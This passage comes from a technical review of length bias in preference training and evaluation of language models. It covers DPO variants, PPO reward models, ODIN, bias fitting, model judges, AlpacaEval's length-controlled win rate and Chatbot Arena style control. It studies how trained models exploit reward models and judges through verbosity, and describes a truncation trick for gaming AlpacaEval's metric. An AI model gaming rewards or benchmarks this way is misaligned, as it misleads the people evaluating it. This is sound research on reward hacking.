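$$\log\hat\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{l_p}\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}) + \alpha\sum_{i=l_p+1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the method is ordinary DPO. Liu and colleagues motivated it with the derivative argument, which fails at the level of the model's parameters, but the method does not depend on that argument. They used it to train six models on UltraFeedback, and also trained each one with SamPO and with R-DPO, the length-penalised version of DPO. The table gives average answer lengths in tokens on AlpacaEval 2.

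| Starting model | Start | DPO | R-DPO | SamPO | LD-DPO | Length-controlled win rate, DPO → LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, supervised | 220 | 266 | 198 | 259 | 208 | 6.7% → 10.4% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 452 | 487 | 461 | 484 | 449 | 25.5% → 28.2% |
| Llama3-8B, supervised | 167 | 235 | 155 | 200 | 144 | 12.6% → 16.8% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 326 | 393 | 318 | 368 | 308 | 40.2% → 44.0% |
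| Qwen2-7B, supervised | 173 | 204 | 168 | 187 | 155 | 10.2% → 12.1% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 373 | 437 | 365 | 399 | 356 | 35.6% → 40.9% |

LD-DPO's answers were 8–39% shorter than DPO's, which Liu and colleagues round to 10–40%. They were also shorter than the starting model's in every setting, so the discount more than cancelled the lengthening that DPO causes. SamPO shortened answers much less, by 1–15%.

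R-DPO is the most informative comparison for the question of likelihood, because its response lengths are within 13 tokens of LD-DPO's in all six settings even though it leaves the summed log-ratios unchanged. The shorter responses after LD-DPO therefore do not prove that the likelihood term caused the long ones. LD-DPO had higher win rates, but Liu and colleagues tried ten values of $\alpha$ for it and only one setting for R-DPO.

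They also applied the discount to one kind of pair at a time, using Llama3-8B-Instruct. Discounting the extra tokens only when the chosen response was longer cut the average answer from 393 tokens to 352. Discounting them only when the rejected response was longer cut it to 351, and discounting them in both cases cut it to 308. The separate reductions of 41 and 42 tokens add up to 83, close to the combined reduction of 85.

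This result fits none of the simple explanations for verbosity. If the derivative argument is right, long rejected responses should hardly affect output length. If the gradient in the model's parameters determines length, they should make the model stop sooner, so discounting them should make answers longer. The weight $s$, which shrinks as a pair's margin grows, may explain the result. A long rejected response has many tokens whose likelihood can be lowered, so its pair may quickly reach a wide margin and then have little effect on training. Discounting the extra tokens would keep such pairs, whose chosen responses are the shorter ones, influential for longer. Tracking $s$ separately for pairs with longer rejected responses and pairs with longer chosen responses would test this explanation.

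Answers became much shorter as Liu and colleagues lowered $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.5, but lowering it further to 0 made little difference. Scores were best at 0.5. They infer that the later part of a long response contains real preferences as well as a preference for length. The best value was lower for Llama2-13B-Chat (0.3) and higher for Qwen2-7B-Instruct (0.6). They interpret this as a sign that weaker models are more sensitive to length.

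With $\alpha = 0$, the loss ignores everything beyond the length of the shorter response. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) introduced POET (prefix-oriented equal-length training), which has the same effect because it cuts both responses to equal length before training. But POET is meant to make the loss depend more on early tokens, which influence everything a model writes afterwards. The paper reports that POET raises AlpacaEval 2 scores for both DPO and SimPO. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that such truncation also shortens outputs, though hardly more than giving the extra tokens half weight does.

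### Faults of dividing by length

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) argue in *REFA* that length normalisation creates a new shortcut. They confirmed on UltraFeedback, with the base Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B models, that longer coherent responses tend to have higher mean log-likelihoods. A loss such as SimPO's pushes down the mean for rejected responses. Since shorter responses tend to have lower means, they conclude that a model can reduce the loss by making poor responses shorter, without learning what is wrong with them.

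This argument has a gap, because the rejected responses in a fixed dataset have fixed lengths. The model can still make stopping more likely at every position inside a rejected response, which takes probability away from the token that follows. Raising the chance of stopping from almost zero to 10% throughout would lower the mean log-likelihood by about 0.1 nat. The same change would lower the summed log-likelihood of a 300-token response by about 32 nats, so dividing by length does not create this effect. The argument is stronger for iterative training, in which the model generates the next round's responses and can shorten them.

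There is some evidence that length-normalised losses can make answers too short. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia on HH with SimPO, its answers averaged 14.8 tokens, and one was the single word "Sure!". GPT-4 still preferred these answers to the supervised model's 79% of the time. But SimPO does not always shorten answers, and it doubled their length in Meng and colleagues' Mistral-Base setting.

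REFA's remedy acts on the token that ends a response. For each response $y$ it adds the penalty

$$\lambda\,P_\theta(\text{end at }|y|)\,\max(0,\ L - |y|)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength and $L$ is the length of the longest response to the same prompt. This discourages the model from stopping where the shorter responses stop, whether they are good or bad. With REFA, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a raw win rate of 60.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and a length-controlled one of 52.2%. A raw rate well above the controlled one usually means that a model's answers are longer than the baseline's, as one would expect from a penalty on stopping early.

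Division by length can also make answers longer. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning method for reasoning models, the model writes several answers to a question and learns from how each one's reward compares with the group's average. The original version divides each answer's loss by its length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that this spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens. A 1,000-token wrong answer then receives a tenth of the per-token penalty of a 100-token one, so training favours long wrong answers over short ones. Removing the division made wrong answers shorter.

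*Back to Basics* (2026), which also studies reasoning, raises a different objection, that averaging over the whole response dilutes informative tokens with trivial ones. Only about 20% of token positions have much influence on the course of a solution, and at most of the others the model already gives one token a probability over 90%. The method therefore averages over only the 20% of positions where the model is least certain.

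### Holding the likelihood steady

None of the experiments on averaging, sampling or discounting reports output length alongside the likelihood of chosen responses. A more direct test would be to control that likelihood and measure whether output length changes with it.

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, come close to this. Working at Apple, they trace likelihood displacement to a missing constraint on the pair's total probability. Their method, N-DPO, adds a penalty to length-normalised DPO:

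$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2$$

Here $\bar\pi(y\mid x) = \pi(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. If this mean starts at 0.37 for both responses and training lowers it to 0.30 for the rejected one, the penalty is zero only if it rises to 0.44 for the chosen one. Keeping the sum of the two means constant discourages both likelihoods from falling together, but it does not strictly prevent probability from moving elsewhere, because the means are not true probabilities.

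When Im and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, the likelihood of the chosen responses stayed roughly constant under N-DPO but fell under DPO. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 25.0% for N-DPO, 21.7% for DPO and 18.8% for the starting model. Two methods that push the likelihood of chosen responses up without a limit scored below the starting model, with 4.1% for DPO with an added supervised loss and 15.9% for DPO-Positive.

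Im and colleagues also found that a few outlier tokens account for much of the change in likelihood. Under DPO, most of the Llama model's tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each response was typically around −10. By a rough calculation from their published counts for two other models, outliers made up 4.9% of tokens for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 1.8% for OLMo-7B, and their combined fall equalled about two-thirds of the net fall over all tokens in each model. A drop in a response's mean log-likelihood may therefore reflect large changes in a handful of tokens while the rest barely change, which is another reason not to expect it to track output length closely.

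Some of the outliers are still relevant to length because they are tokens that end a response. For OLMo under DPO, there were 37 of these in a sample of about 55,000 tokens. If responses averaged 250 tokens, about one response in six ended with such an outlier. At each one, the probability of stopping had fallen to 14% or less of its earlier value. The sample may include rejected responses as well as chosen ones, so this does not establish that the model had become less likely to stop where good answers stop.

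The penalty helped less consistently than the Llama results suggest. For Mistral, the outliers were worse under N-DPO, with an average log-ratio of −6.0 compared with −4.1 under DPO. The N-DPO runs also used learning rates about three times as high as the DPO runs.

Im and colleagues do not report output lengths, but their win rates suggest that the penalty did not change answer lengths much. They compared length-normalised DPO with and without the penalty, and the gap between raw and length-controlled win rates was nearly the same in both cases. It went from 2.1 to 2.4 percentage points for Llama, from −3.7 to −3.9 for Mistral and from 1.4 to 1.2 for OLMo. A large change in length would probably have moved the gap further, but the gap is only a crude measure of length. The paper's likelihood curves also compare N-DPO with ordinary DPO, not with the length-normalised version.

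Lu and colleagues' results for a hybrid of DPO and a supervised loss point in the opposite direction. The hybrid's answers were shorter than DPO's in all four settings, by 10–23% in three of them and by 83% on HH. This would fit a negative link between the likelihood of chosen responses and output length. But the chosen responses in TL;DR and HH are much shorter than DPO's outputs, so imitating their length could explain the direction of the change. Shi and colleagues' version of this experiment has the same problem.

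### Evenness of token probabilities

A reward need not depend on the level of likelihood at all. Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, start from a theory in psycholinguistics that people prefer language in which information arrives at an even rate. Their method, UIDPO, keeps SimPO's loss but replaces the mean log-likelihood with

$$r(x,y) = \beta\big(\alpha\,U_{\mathrm{global}} - (1-\alpha)\,U_{\mathrm{local}}\big)$$

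$U_{\mathrm{global}}$ is the standard deviation of the response's token log-probabilities. $U_{\mathrm{local}}$ measures how abruptly they change from one token to the next, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The reward is therefore higher for responses whose log-probabilities vary overall but change smoothly between tokens.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with UIDPO at its best setting produced answers averaging 1,825 in length on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 1,861 for SimPO. Li and Xu label these lengths as tokens, but they compare them with published figures that are in characters. The 2% difference in length is too small to mean much. The length-controlled win rates were 49.0% for UIDPO and 51.9% for SimPO.

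In Li and Xu's ablations, answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct had an average length of 1,500 before training. The average fell to 812 when the reward was $U_{\mathrm{global}}$ alone and rose to 7,221 when its sign was reversed. Li and Xu attribute the increase to long stretches of nonsense, which lower the standard deviation. Neither reward sums log-likelihoods over tokens, so a model can exploit length even when the reward does not explicitly depend on the number of tokens.

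Li and Xu also varied the target margin $\gamma$ alone. In their training curves, a larger margin made the mean log-likelihood of chosen responses fall more sharply, but output length barely changed. At $\gamma/\beta$ ratios of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3, answers averaged 1,828, 1,825 and 1,793 for Llama, and 1,519, 1,494 and 1,477 for Mistral. This is the most direct evidence from a training experiment that the likelihood of chosen responses can change considerably while output length stays almost the same. However, it comes from one unusual loss, and the Mistral results give reason for caution about single runs, because answers averaged 4,229 at a ratio of 0.7 but about 1,500 at 0.5 and 0.9.

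## Length exploitation in RLHF with a separate reward model

RLHF with a separate reward model uses the chosen responses only to train that reward model. The language model then trains on its own responses, and nothing in this phase directly raises the likelihood of a chosen response, but outputs still get longer. Stiennon and colleagues noticed this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of the method, and adjusted for length when comparing their models' summaries with human-written ones. Later work mostly dismissed it as a side effect of PPO, until Singhal, Xu and colleagues investigated the cause in *A Long Way to Go* (2023).

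Log-likelihoods do play a part in reinforcement learning, but they are those of the model's own answers. The KL penalty depends on them, but it tends to grow with length and so works against long answers, if anything. The update itself also changes log-likelihoods. ReMax, a simpler relative of PPO that Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use in *ODIN*, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(\hat r(x,y) - \hat r(x,\bar y)\big)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

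where $y$ is a sampled answer, $\bar y$ is the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token, and $\hat r$ is the reward minus the KL penalty. Answers that score higher than $\bar y$ become more likely and the others less likely. The log-likelihood here is a sum over tokens, as in DPO. Averaged over many samples, however, the update follows the gradient of the average $\hat r$, so any systematic lengthening should come from the reward.

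### PPO and DPO on the same data

Singhal and colleagues used three preference datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange forums, with upvotes as labels. RLCD has 40,000 synthetic pairs, and a model wrote the worse reply in each after being told, for example, to be unhelpful. Starting from fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, they trained models on each dataset with PPO and also with DPO, reporting the DPO results in an appendix. Lengths in the table are in tokens.

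| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response in the data | 169 | 236 | 45 |
| Starting model's outputs | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Outputs after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Outputs after DPO | 164 | 248 | 68 |
| Accuracy of always picking the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

PPO lengthened outputs by 130%, 27% and 59%, and DPO by 64%, 22% and 15%. The Stack figures understate the growth, because generation stopped at 256 tokens and nearly every PPO answer must have reached that limit.

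A reward that favours length is therefore enough to cause length exploitation, even without a loss that raises the likelihood of chosen responses. Both methods can learn such a reward from the same pairs.

This does not rule out DPO's loss as a cause of length bias, because DPO could learn a preference for length from the data and then increase it through the way it uses likelihood. If that increase were large, one might expect DPO to write longer answers than PPO, but it wrote shorter ones. However, the runs were not matched for KL divergence, and Park and colleagues found that DPO's output length depends on $\beta$, so a DPO run with a smaller $\beta$ might have written longer answers than PPO.

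On WebGPT, DPO's answers ended up about as long as those in the dataset, so the model may have partly imitated them, while PPO's answers were much longer. Imitation cannot explain the increase on RLCD, where the starting model already wrote longer answers than those in the dataset and DPO lengthened them further.

PPO does not seem to lengthen outputs by itself. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness, whose scores correlated negatively with length (about −0.3), probably because a short refusal is usually harmless. PPO with this reward model did not make outputs longer.

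### How much of the reward gain comes from length

PPO can raise the reward by improving answers of a given length or by making them longer. To separate the two effects, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and averaged the gain in reward within each band. If training only lengthened answers from 100 to 200 tokens, and answers of each length scored the same as before, the gain within bands would be zero however much the overall reward rose.

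On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within length bands, so length accounted for 98% of the gain. The share was 73% on RLCD and 47% on Stack, where answers had little room to grow. The WebGPT figure is less certain because few answers from before and after training fell into the same bands. But length still accounted for 85% of the gain in a run with a KL penalty three times as strong, where outputs stayed much shorter. The method also counts any benefit from useful content in the extra tokens as an effect of length.

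In another experiment they replaced the learned reward with a formula that depends only on length:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target length $L$ was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Simulated annotators, built from several OpenAI models, preferred the resulting answers to those of the starting model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time, respectively. They preferred ordinary PPO's answers to the starting model's 58%, 58% and 63% of the time.

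These annotators may favour length themselves, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the model rewarded for length averaged 118 tokens. Taking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave longer answers (141 tokens) but a lower win rate (48%), as did removing the KL penalty (167 tokens and 53%). Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition and padding, so the model has to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Some of the gain they attribute to length may therefore be real improvement.

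### Changing PPO or changing the data

The preference for length was much stronger in the reward models than in the data. On WebGPT, the longer response was labelled better only 56% of the time, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues tracked each training pair over several epochs and found that the gap in reward between the two responses stayed near zero for most pairs. When the gap was large, the longer response usually had the higher reward, even if it was labelled worse. A small set of easy, length-biased pairs may therefore have shaped the whole reward model.

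They tried four changes to PPO: a stronger KL penalty, rescaled rewards, a length penalty, and leaving out responses above a length threshold. They also tried three changes to the reward model's training data. Balancing removes pairs until chosen responses are longer than rejected ones as often as they are shorter, and by the same amounts. Augmentation adds pairs in which a prompt's rejected response is preferred to a response to a different prompt. Truncation keeps only the pairs that an earlier reward model could not separate clearly. Each cell gives the average output length in tokens and the win rate against ordinary PPO.

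| Run | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Ordinary PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
| No long answers | 127, 48% | failed | failed |
| Balanced data | failed | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
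| Augmented data | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Truncated data | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

In the failed runs, the reward did not rise during training. No change to PPO brought length back to its starting level, but balancing the Stack data made answers 27% shorter than the starting model's and gave a 57% win rate against ordinary PPO. The algorithm was the same, so the lengthening on Stack came from the preference data through the reward model.

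Balancing does not fix length bias on every dataset, however. It cut the WebGPT reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, and on RLCD it only lowered the correlation with length from 0.67 to 0.62. Augmentation lowered the RLCD correlation further, to 0.43, but the trained model's answers grew from 94 to 112 tokens. A reward model's correlation with length therefore does not reliably predict how long the trained model's answers will be.

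### Separating length from quality

Several groups have tried to isolate the length preference inside the reward model and then discard it. Rc-BT uses length instructions for this. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, train two reward models together as a product of experts, which multiplies their scores. The main expert has 7 billion parameters. The other has 560 million parameters, a higher learning rate, and random noise added to its input, which obscures the meaning of the text but not its length. If the small expert accounts for length, training pushes the main expert less strongly to learn it. PPO then uses the main expert alone. In a plot of 4,000 answers, the main expert's rewards were more even across lengths than an ordinary reward model's. But the small expert can learn more than length, so discarding it could also discard other simple but useful signals.

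ODIN makes the separation explicit. Its reward model has two outputs, a quality reward $r^Q$ and a length reward $r^L$, and their sum has to predict the human preference. An extra loss term is

$$\big|\rho(r^Q, |y|)\big| - \rho(r^L, |y|)$$

where $\rho$ is Pearson's correlation within a training batch. Minimising this pushes the quality reward's correlation with length towards 0 and the length reward's towards 1. Another term keeps the two outputs' weight vectors at right angles. Reinforcement learning then uses $r^Q$ only. On human-labelled OpenAssistant conversations, the rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.422 for an ordinary reward model and 0.008 for ODIN, while accuracy slipped from 70.1% to 69.2%. Policies trained with ODIN also scored higher than those trained with an ordinary reward model at the same output length, once answers averaged at least 210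 tokens.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, object that such methods assume a linear relation between length and reward. They first train an ordinary reward model, then a small network that predicts a response's reward from its length alone. Further training alternates between the two networks every eight steps and lowers the correlation between the reward and this prediction. In the fitted curve, reward rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly.

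Testing the reward models on pairs of responses shows how much length preference remains. The last column below is an estimate of how often each model picks the longer response, calculated from its accuracy on the two kinds of pair. The human labels favour the longer response in 66% of the Vicuna test pairs and 58% of the others.

| Reward model | Accuracy, chosen longer | Accuracy, rejected longer | Picks the longer |
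|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% | 78% |
| Vicuna-7B, ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bias fitting | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 69% |
| Gemma2-9B, ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 63% |
| Gemma2-9B, bias fitting | 69.1% | 66.4% | 54% |

ODIN's correlation with length was almost zero, but it still picked the longer response more often than the human raters did. Bias fitting came much closer to the raters' rate. The right rate is still unclear, since people may have good reasons to prefer some longer answers.

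### Calibration after training

Post-hoc reward calibration, which Huang, Qiu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, needs no retraining. It uses local regression, fitting a line to responses of similar length, to estimate the expected reward at each length, and subtracts that estimate from the score.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested this calibration on five reward models, each of which scored 64 candidate answers to every AlpacaEval prompt. Calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts pooled together, but slightly increased it among answers to the same prompt, from 0.10 to 0.12. On GSM8K mathematics problems, the same-prompt correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.10, and the accuracy of the top-scoring answers fell from 62.1% to 61.2%.

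Pooling answers across prompts explains the discrepancy. Suppose answers to one prompt average 100 tokens and a reward of 0, answers to another average 300 tokens and a reward of 2, and length makes no difference within either prompt. The pooled trend is 0.01 per token. Subtracting it puts a 350-token answer to the second prompt 1 point behind an equally good 250-token answer, so the calibration creates a bias against length. ODIN's correlation can mislead in the same way because it is computed across a batch of different prompts. Fein and colleagues were testing the calibration against their own method, but the pooling problem exists whichever method is better.

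### What recent reward models still show

Four of the five reward models are recent, one from the Allen Institute for AI and three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. Their developers curated the training data to avoid rewarding verbosity. The fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa. Fein and colleagues gave each model a correct and an incorrect answer to school mathematics problems. The correct answers were either concise, averaging 171 words, or padded by a language model to 477 words. The incorrect answers averaged 184 words.

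Their correction averages the difference between the reward model's internal activations on padded and concise answers, then removes that direction from the activations before the model computes a reward. They derived the direction from the mathematics problems, then measured Spearman's correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

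| Reward model | Accuracy, concise / padded | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% / 83.7% | 0.611 (0.597–0.624) | 0.067 (0.047–0.087) |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% / 56.2% | 0.369 (0.350–0.389) | 0.441 (0.423–0.460) |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% / 67.7% | 0.267 (0.247–0.289) | 0.305 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% / 71.0% | 0.296 (0.275–0.316) | 0.305 (0.284–0.326) |
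| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% / 67.5% | 0.465 (0.447–0.482) | 0.496 (0.479–0.513) |

(The printed interval for the corrected Skywork Llama model, 0.256–0.298, does not contain its own estimate, so at least one of those figures is wrong.)

DeBERTa strongly favours padding, while all four recent models penalise it, sometimes enough to score a wrong answer above a long correct one. Yet the same four models' rewards correlate positively with response length on RewardBench 2. These correlations pool many prompts and do not control for quality, so they may partly reflect better answers being longer. When the recent models scored AlpacaEval answers to the same prompt, the correlations were much weaker, between −0.06 and 0.13.

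The correction almost eliminated DeBERTa's correlation but raised AllenAI's from 0.369 to 0.441. This increase may have occurred because the correction removed the AllenAI model's penalty on verbosity. The model's accuracy on padded correct answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, but on general prompts the same change strengthened a correlation that was already positive. A correction learned from one kind of text can therefore reduce length bias on that text while increasing the usual measure of it on other text.

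Tests on fixed responses also provide little evidence about what happens when a language model trains against the corrected reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that the same correction, with the same scores on a fixed test set, can help or harm depending on the reference model from which training starts. Of the 30 published mitigation studies it surveys, 13 never measured whether the trained model's answers improved.

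### Giving DPO the corrected labels

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues bears more directly on DPO. For each reward model, they replaced the human labels on 8,000 preference pairs with the reward model's own and trained with DPO. The responses, loss and settings stayed the same, so only the choice of winner differed. They also used each reward model to pick the best of eight answers from the starting model, without further training of the language model. The table gives average output lengths in tokens.

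| Reward model | Qwen: DPO | Qwen: best of eight | Gemma: DPO | Gemma: best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 254 | 148 | 267 | 179 |
| Length penalty | 227 | 144 | 250 | 158 |
| ODIN | 244 | 115 | 214 | 168 |
| Bias fitting | 174 | 125 | 189 | 123 |

DPO's answers were 31% shorter for Qwen and 29% shorter for Gemma when the labels came from the bias-fitted reward model instead of the ordinary one. The length-controlled win rate against the starting model rose from 58.6% to 62.2% for Qwen and from 57.4% to 59.5% for Gemma. Much of DPO's verbosity in these runs therefore came from the labels. Likelihood could still play a role, because changing the winner also changes which response the loss is meant to make more likely.

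DPO training also led to much longer answers than best-of-eight selection with the same reward model. Some of that gap is inevitable, since selection can only choose among answers that the starting model already writes. But the reward stopped rising steeply at about 100 tokens, so extending answers to 250 tokens would have added little reward. Because DPO doesn't score new answers from the model during training, it may have extended the length trend in the preference pairs past the point where the reward flattened, as Park and colleagues' account of extrapolation would predict. PPO does score new answers, so training with it against the same reward models would test this explanation. Zhao and colleagues left PPO out because of its computing demands and its sensitivity to settings.

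## Length bias in judges, leaderboards and released models

Language models now supply many of the labels in preference data and also produce the win rates that researchers use to compare training methods. If a judge overrates long answers, training on its labels makes the model write more, and its win rates then count the extra length as an improvement. Leaderboards that rely on human votes also reward long answers if voters favour them.

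### What model judges reward

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) reports a very strong link between answer length and scores. The researchers fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on a range of instruction datasets, and GPT-4 compared each version's answers to the AlpacaEval questions with those of Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Across the versions, win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in an answer.

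The researchers doubt that GPT-4 was counting tokens, and the correlation does not show that it was. A correlation between models' averages can be much stronger than the one between individual answers, and the datasets differed in much more than length. Repetition also adds little to a count of unique tokens, so the measure reflects variety of content more than length.

The win rates did not reflect some real abilities, though. Training on worked reasoning examples raised one model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 14.5% to 40.0%, but the model won only 6.0% of its comparisons. GPT-4 also gave a 7B model trained partly on GPT-written answers a higher win rate (48.6%) than a 65B model trained only on human-written data (43.4%), although people found the larger model's answers acceptable more often.

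Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate length from what usually comes with it. They assume that the quality a judge sees in an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$ has two parts:

$$Q(z\mid x) \propto D(z\mid x) + H(z\mid x)$$

$D$ is desirability, the probability that the judge finds the answer acceptable. It depends on factors such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, but not on length. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. Hu and colleagues measure it as a conditional entropy, using von Neumann's matrix-based method, so it is probably not the same as the negative summed log-likelihood.

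In one experiment, GPT-4 Turbo wrote answers under various instructions and then judged them against its ordinary answers, so a win rate of 50% means no difference. Repeating an ordinary answer three times made it longer without adding information, and the result won less than half the time. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost, although they contained about as much information as the ordinary answers. When the instructions asked only for more or less detail, the detailed answers had the most information and won 65.8% of comparisons, while the concise ones had the least and won 16.0%.

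This judge therefore favoured longer answers only when the extra length carried information. A prompt asking for a detailed, relevant and logical answer raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers to 70.2%, without any training. The experiments support the direction of the effects of desirability and information, but they do not test whether the two effects are additive.

The same preference could enter training data through reward models. All ten reward models that Hu and colleagues tested gave detailed answers the highest average score and concise answers the lowest.

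### Model judges and people

People seem about as sensitive to length as model judges. Human raters in the same study preferred the concise answers to the ordinary ones 10.8% of the time and the detailed answers to the ordinary ones 61.6% of the time, a gap of 50.8 percentage points. The gap for GPT-4 Turbo was 49.9 points.

In *PARIKSHA*, people also favoured longer answers slightly more than the model judge did, but the larger difference was that people declared more ties. When people had found fabricated claims in both answers, they chose a winner in 53% of cases, while the judge did so in 87%. Superficial features such as length may influence a judge more if it picks a winner between two bad answers instead of declaring a tie, but *PARIKSHA* does not test this.

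*REPA* (Pugachev, Fenogenova and colleagues, 2025) tested eight model judges on answers to Russian queries. When judging overall quality, six chose the longer answer only 34–40% of the time, and the other two about 51% of the time. Rates below 50% don't necessarily show a preference for shorter answers, because the judges could also label both answers good or both bad. For example, a judge that did this in 30% of cases and otherwise ignored length would choose the longer answer 35% of the time.

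Pugachev and colleagues do not report how often people chose the longer answer. The judge that chose it most often, GigaChat Lite, also changed half of its overall verdicts when the two answers swapped places, so its choices may be largely noise. The answers came from fairly small open models and had faults such as repetition and sudden interruptions. Length may be a poorer guide to quality in such text than in the output of stronger models.

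An automatic judge may be easier to exploit than people are, even if its average preference for length matches theirs. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that AlpacaEval's designers at first did not control for length because people had shown similar biases on the data they analysed. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, it turned out that models could gain a lot from those biases, in ways that would probably not have worked on people. Agreement with people on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence that a judge will agree with them on answers that a developer has optimised for it.

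### The length-controlled win rate

The length-controlled win rates quoted for the training experiments come from a logistic regression that Dubois and colleagues fit to the judge's verdicts:

$$q = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{|z_m| - |z_b|}{\mathrm{SD}(|z_m| - |z_b|)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the judge prefers model $m$'s answer $z_m$ to the baseline's answer $z_b$. The $\theta$ terms are the two models' general strengths, and $\phi_{m,b}$ sets how much the difference in length matters. The last term accounts for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each instruction, which may affect the two models differently. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length has less effect. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities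 over all instructions.

Suppose a model is slightly weaker than the baseline, with $\theta_m - \theta_b = -0.2$ and $\phi_{m,b} = 0.8$, and ignore the instruction term.

| Length of the model's answers | Length term | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation shorter | −0.61 | 31% | 45% |
| Same as the baseline | 0 | 45% | 45% |
| 1 standard deviation longer | 0.61 | 60% | 45% |
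| 2 standard deviations longer | 0.77 | 64% | 45% |

The model can double its ordinary win rate by writing more, but its length-controlled rate stays at 45%.

Controlling for length reduced but did not eliminate the effect of verbosity on GPT-4 Turbo's win rate. When Dubois and colleagues told the model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%.

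Because $\phi_{m,b}$ is fitted separately for each model, a developer could cheat by cutting answers to a few characters wherever the model does badly, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. Doing this to GPT-4's answers produced an ordinary win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$, which lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

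They also compared their rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Controlling for length raised the rank correlation across 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Arena's voters may also favour length, so the closer match suggests that AlpacaEval had rewarded length more than they did, but not that length has no value.

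### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Arena's operators have since estimated their voters' preference for length. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group then running the site, adds style features to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k s_k\Big)$$

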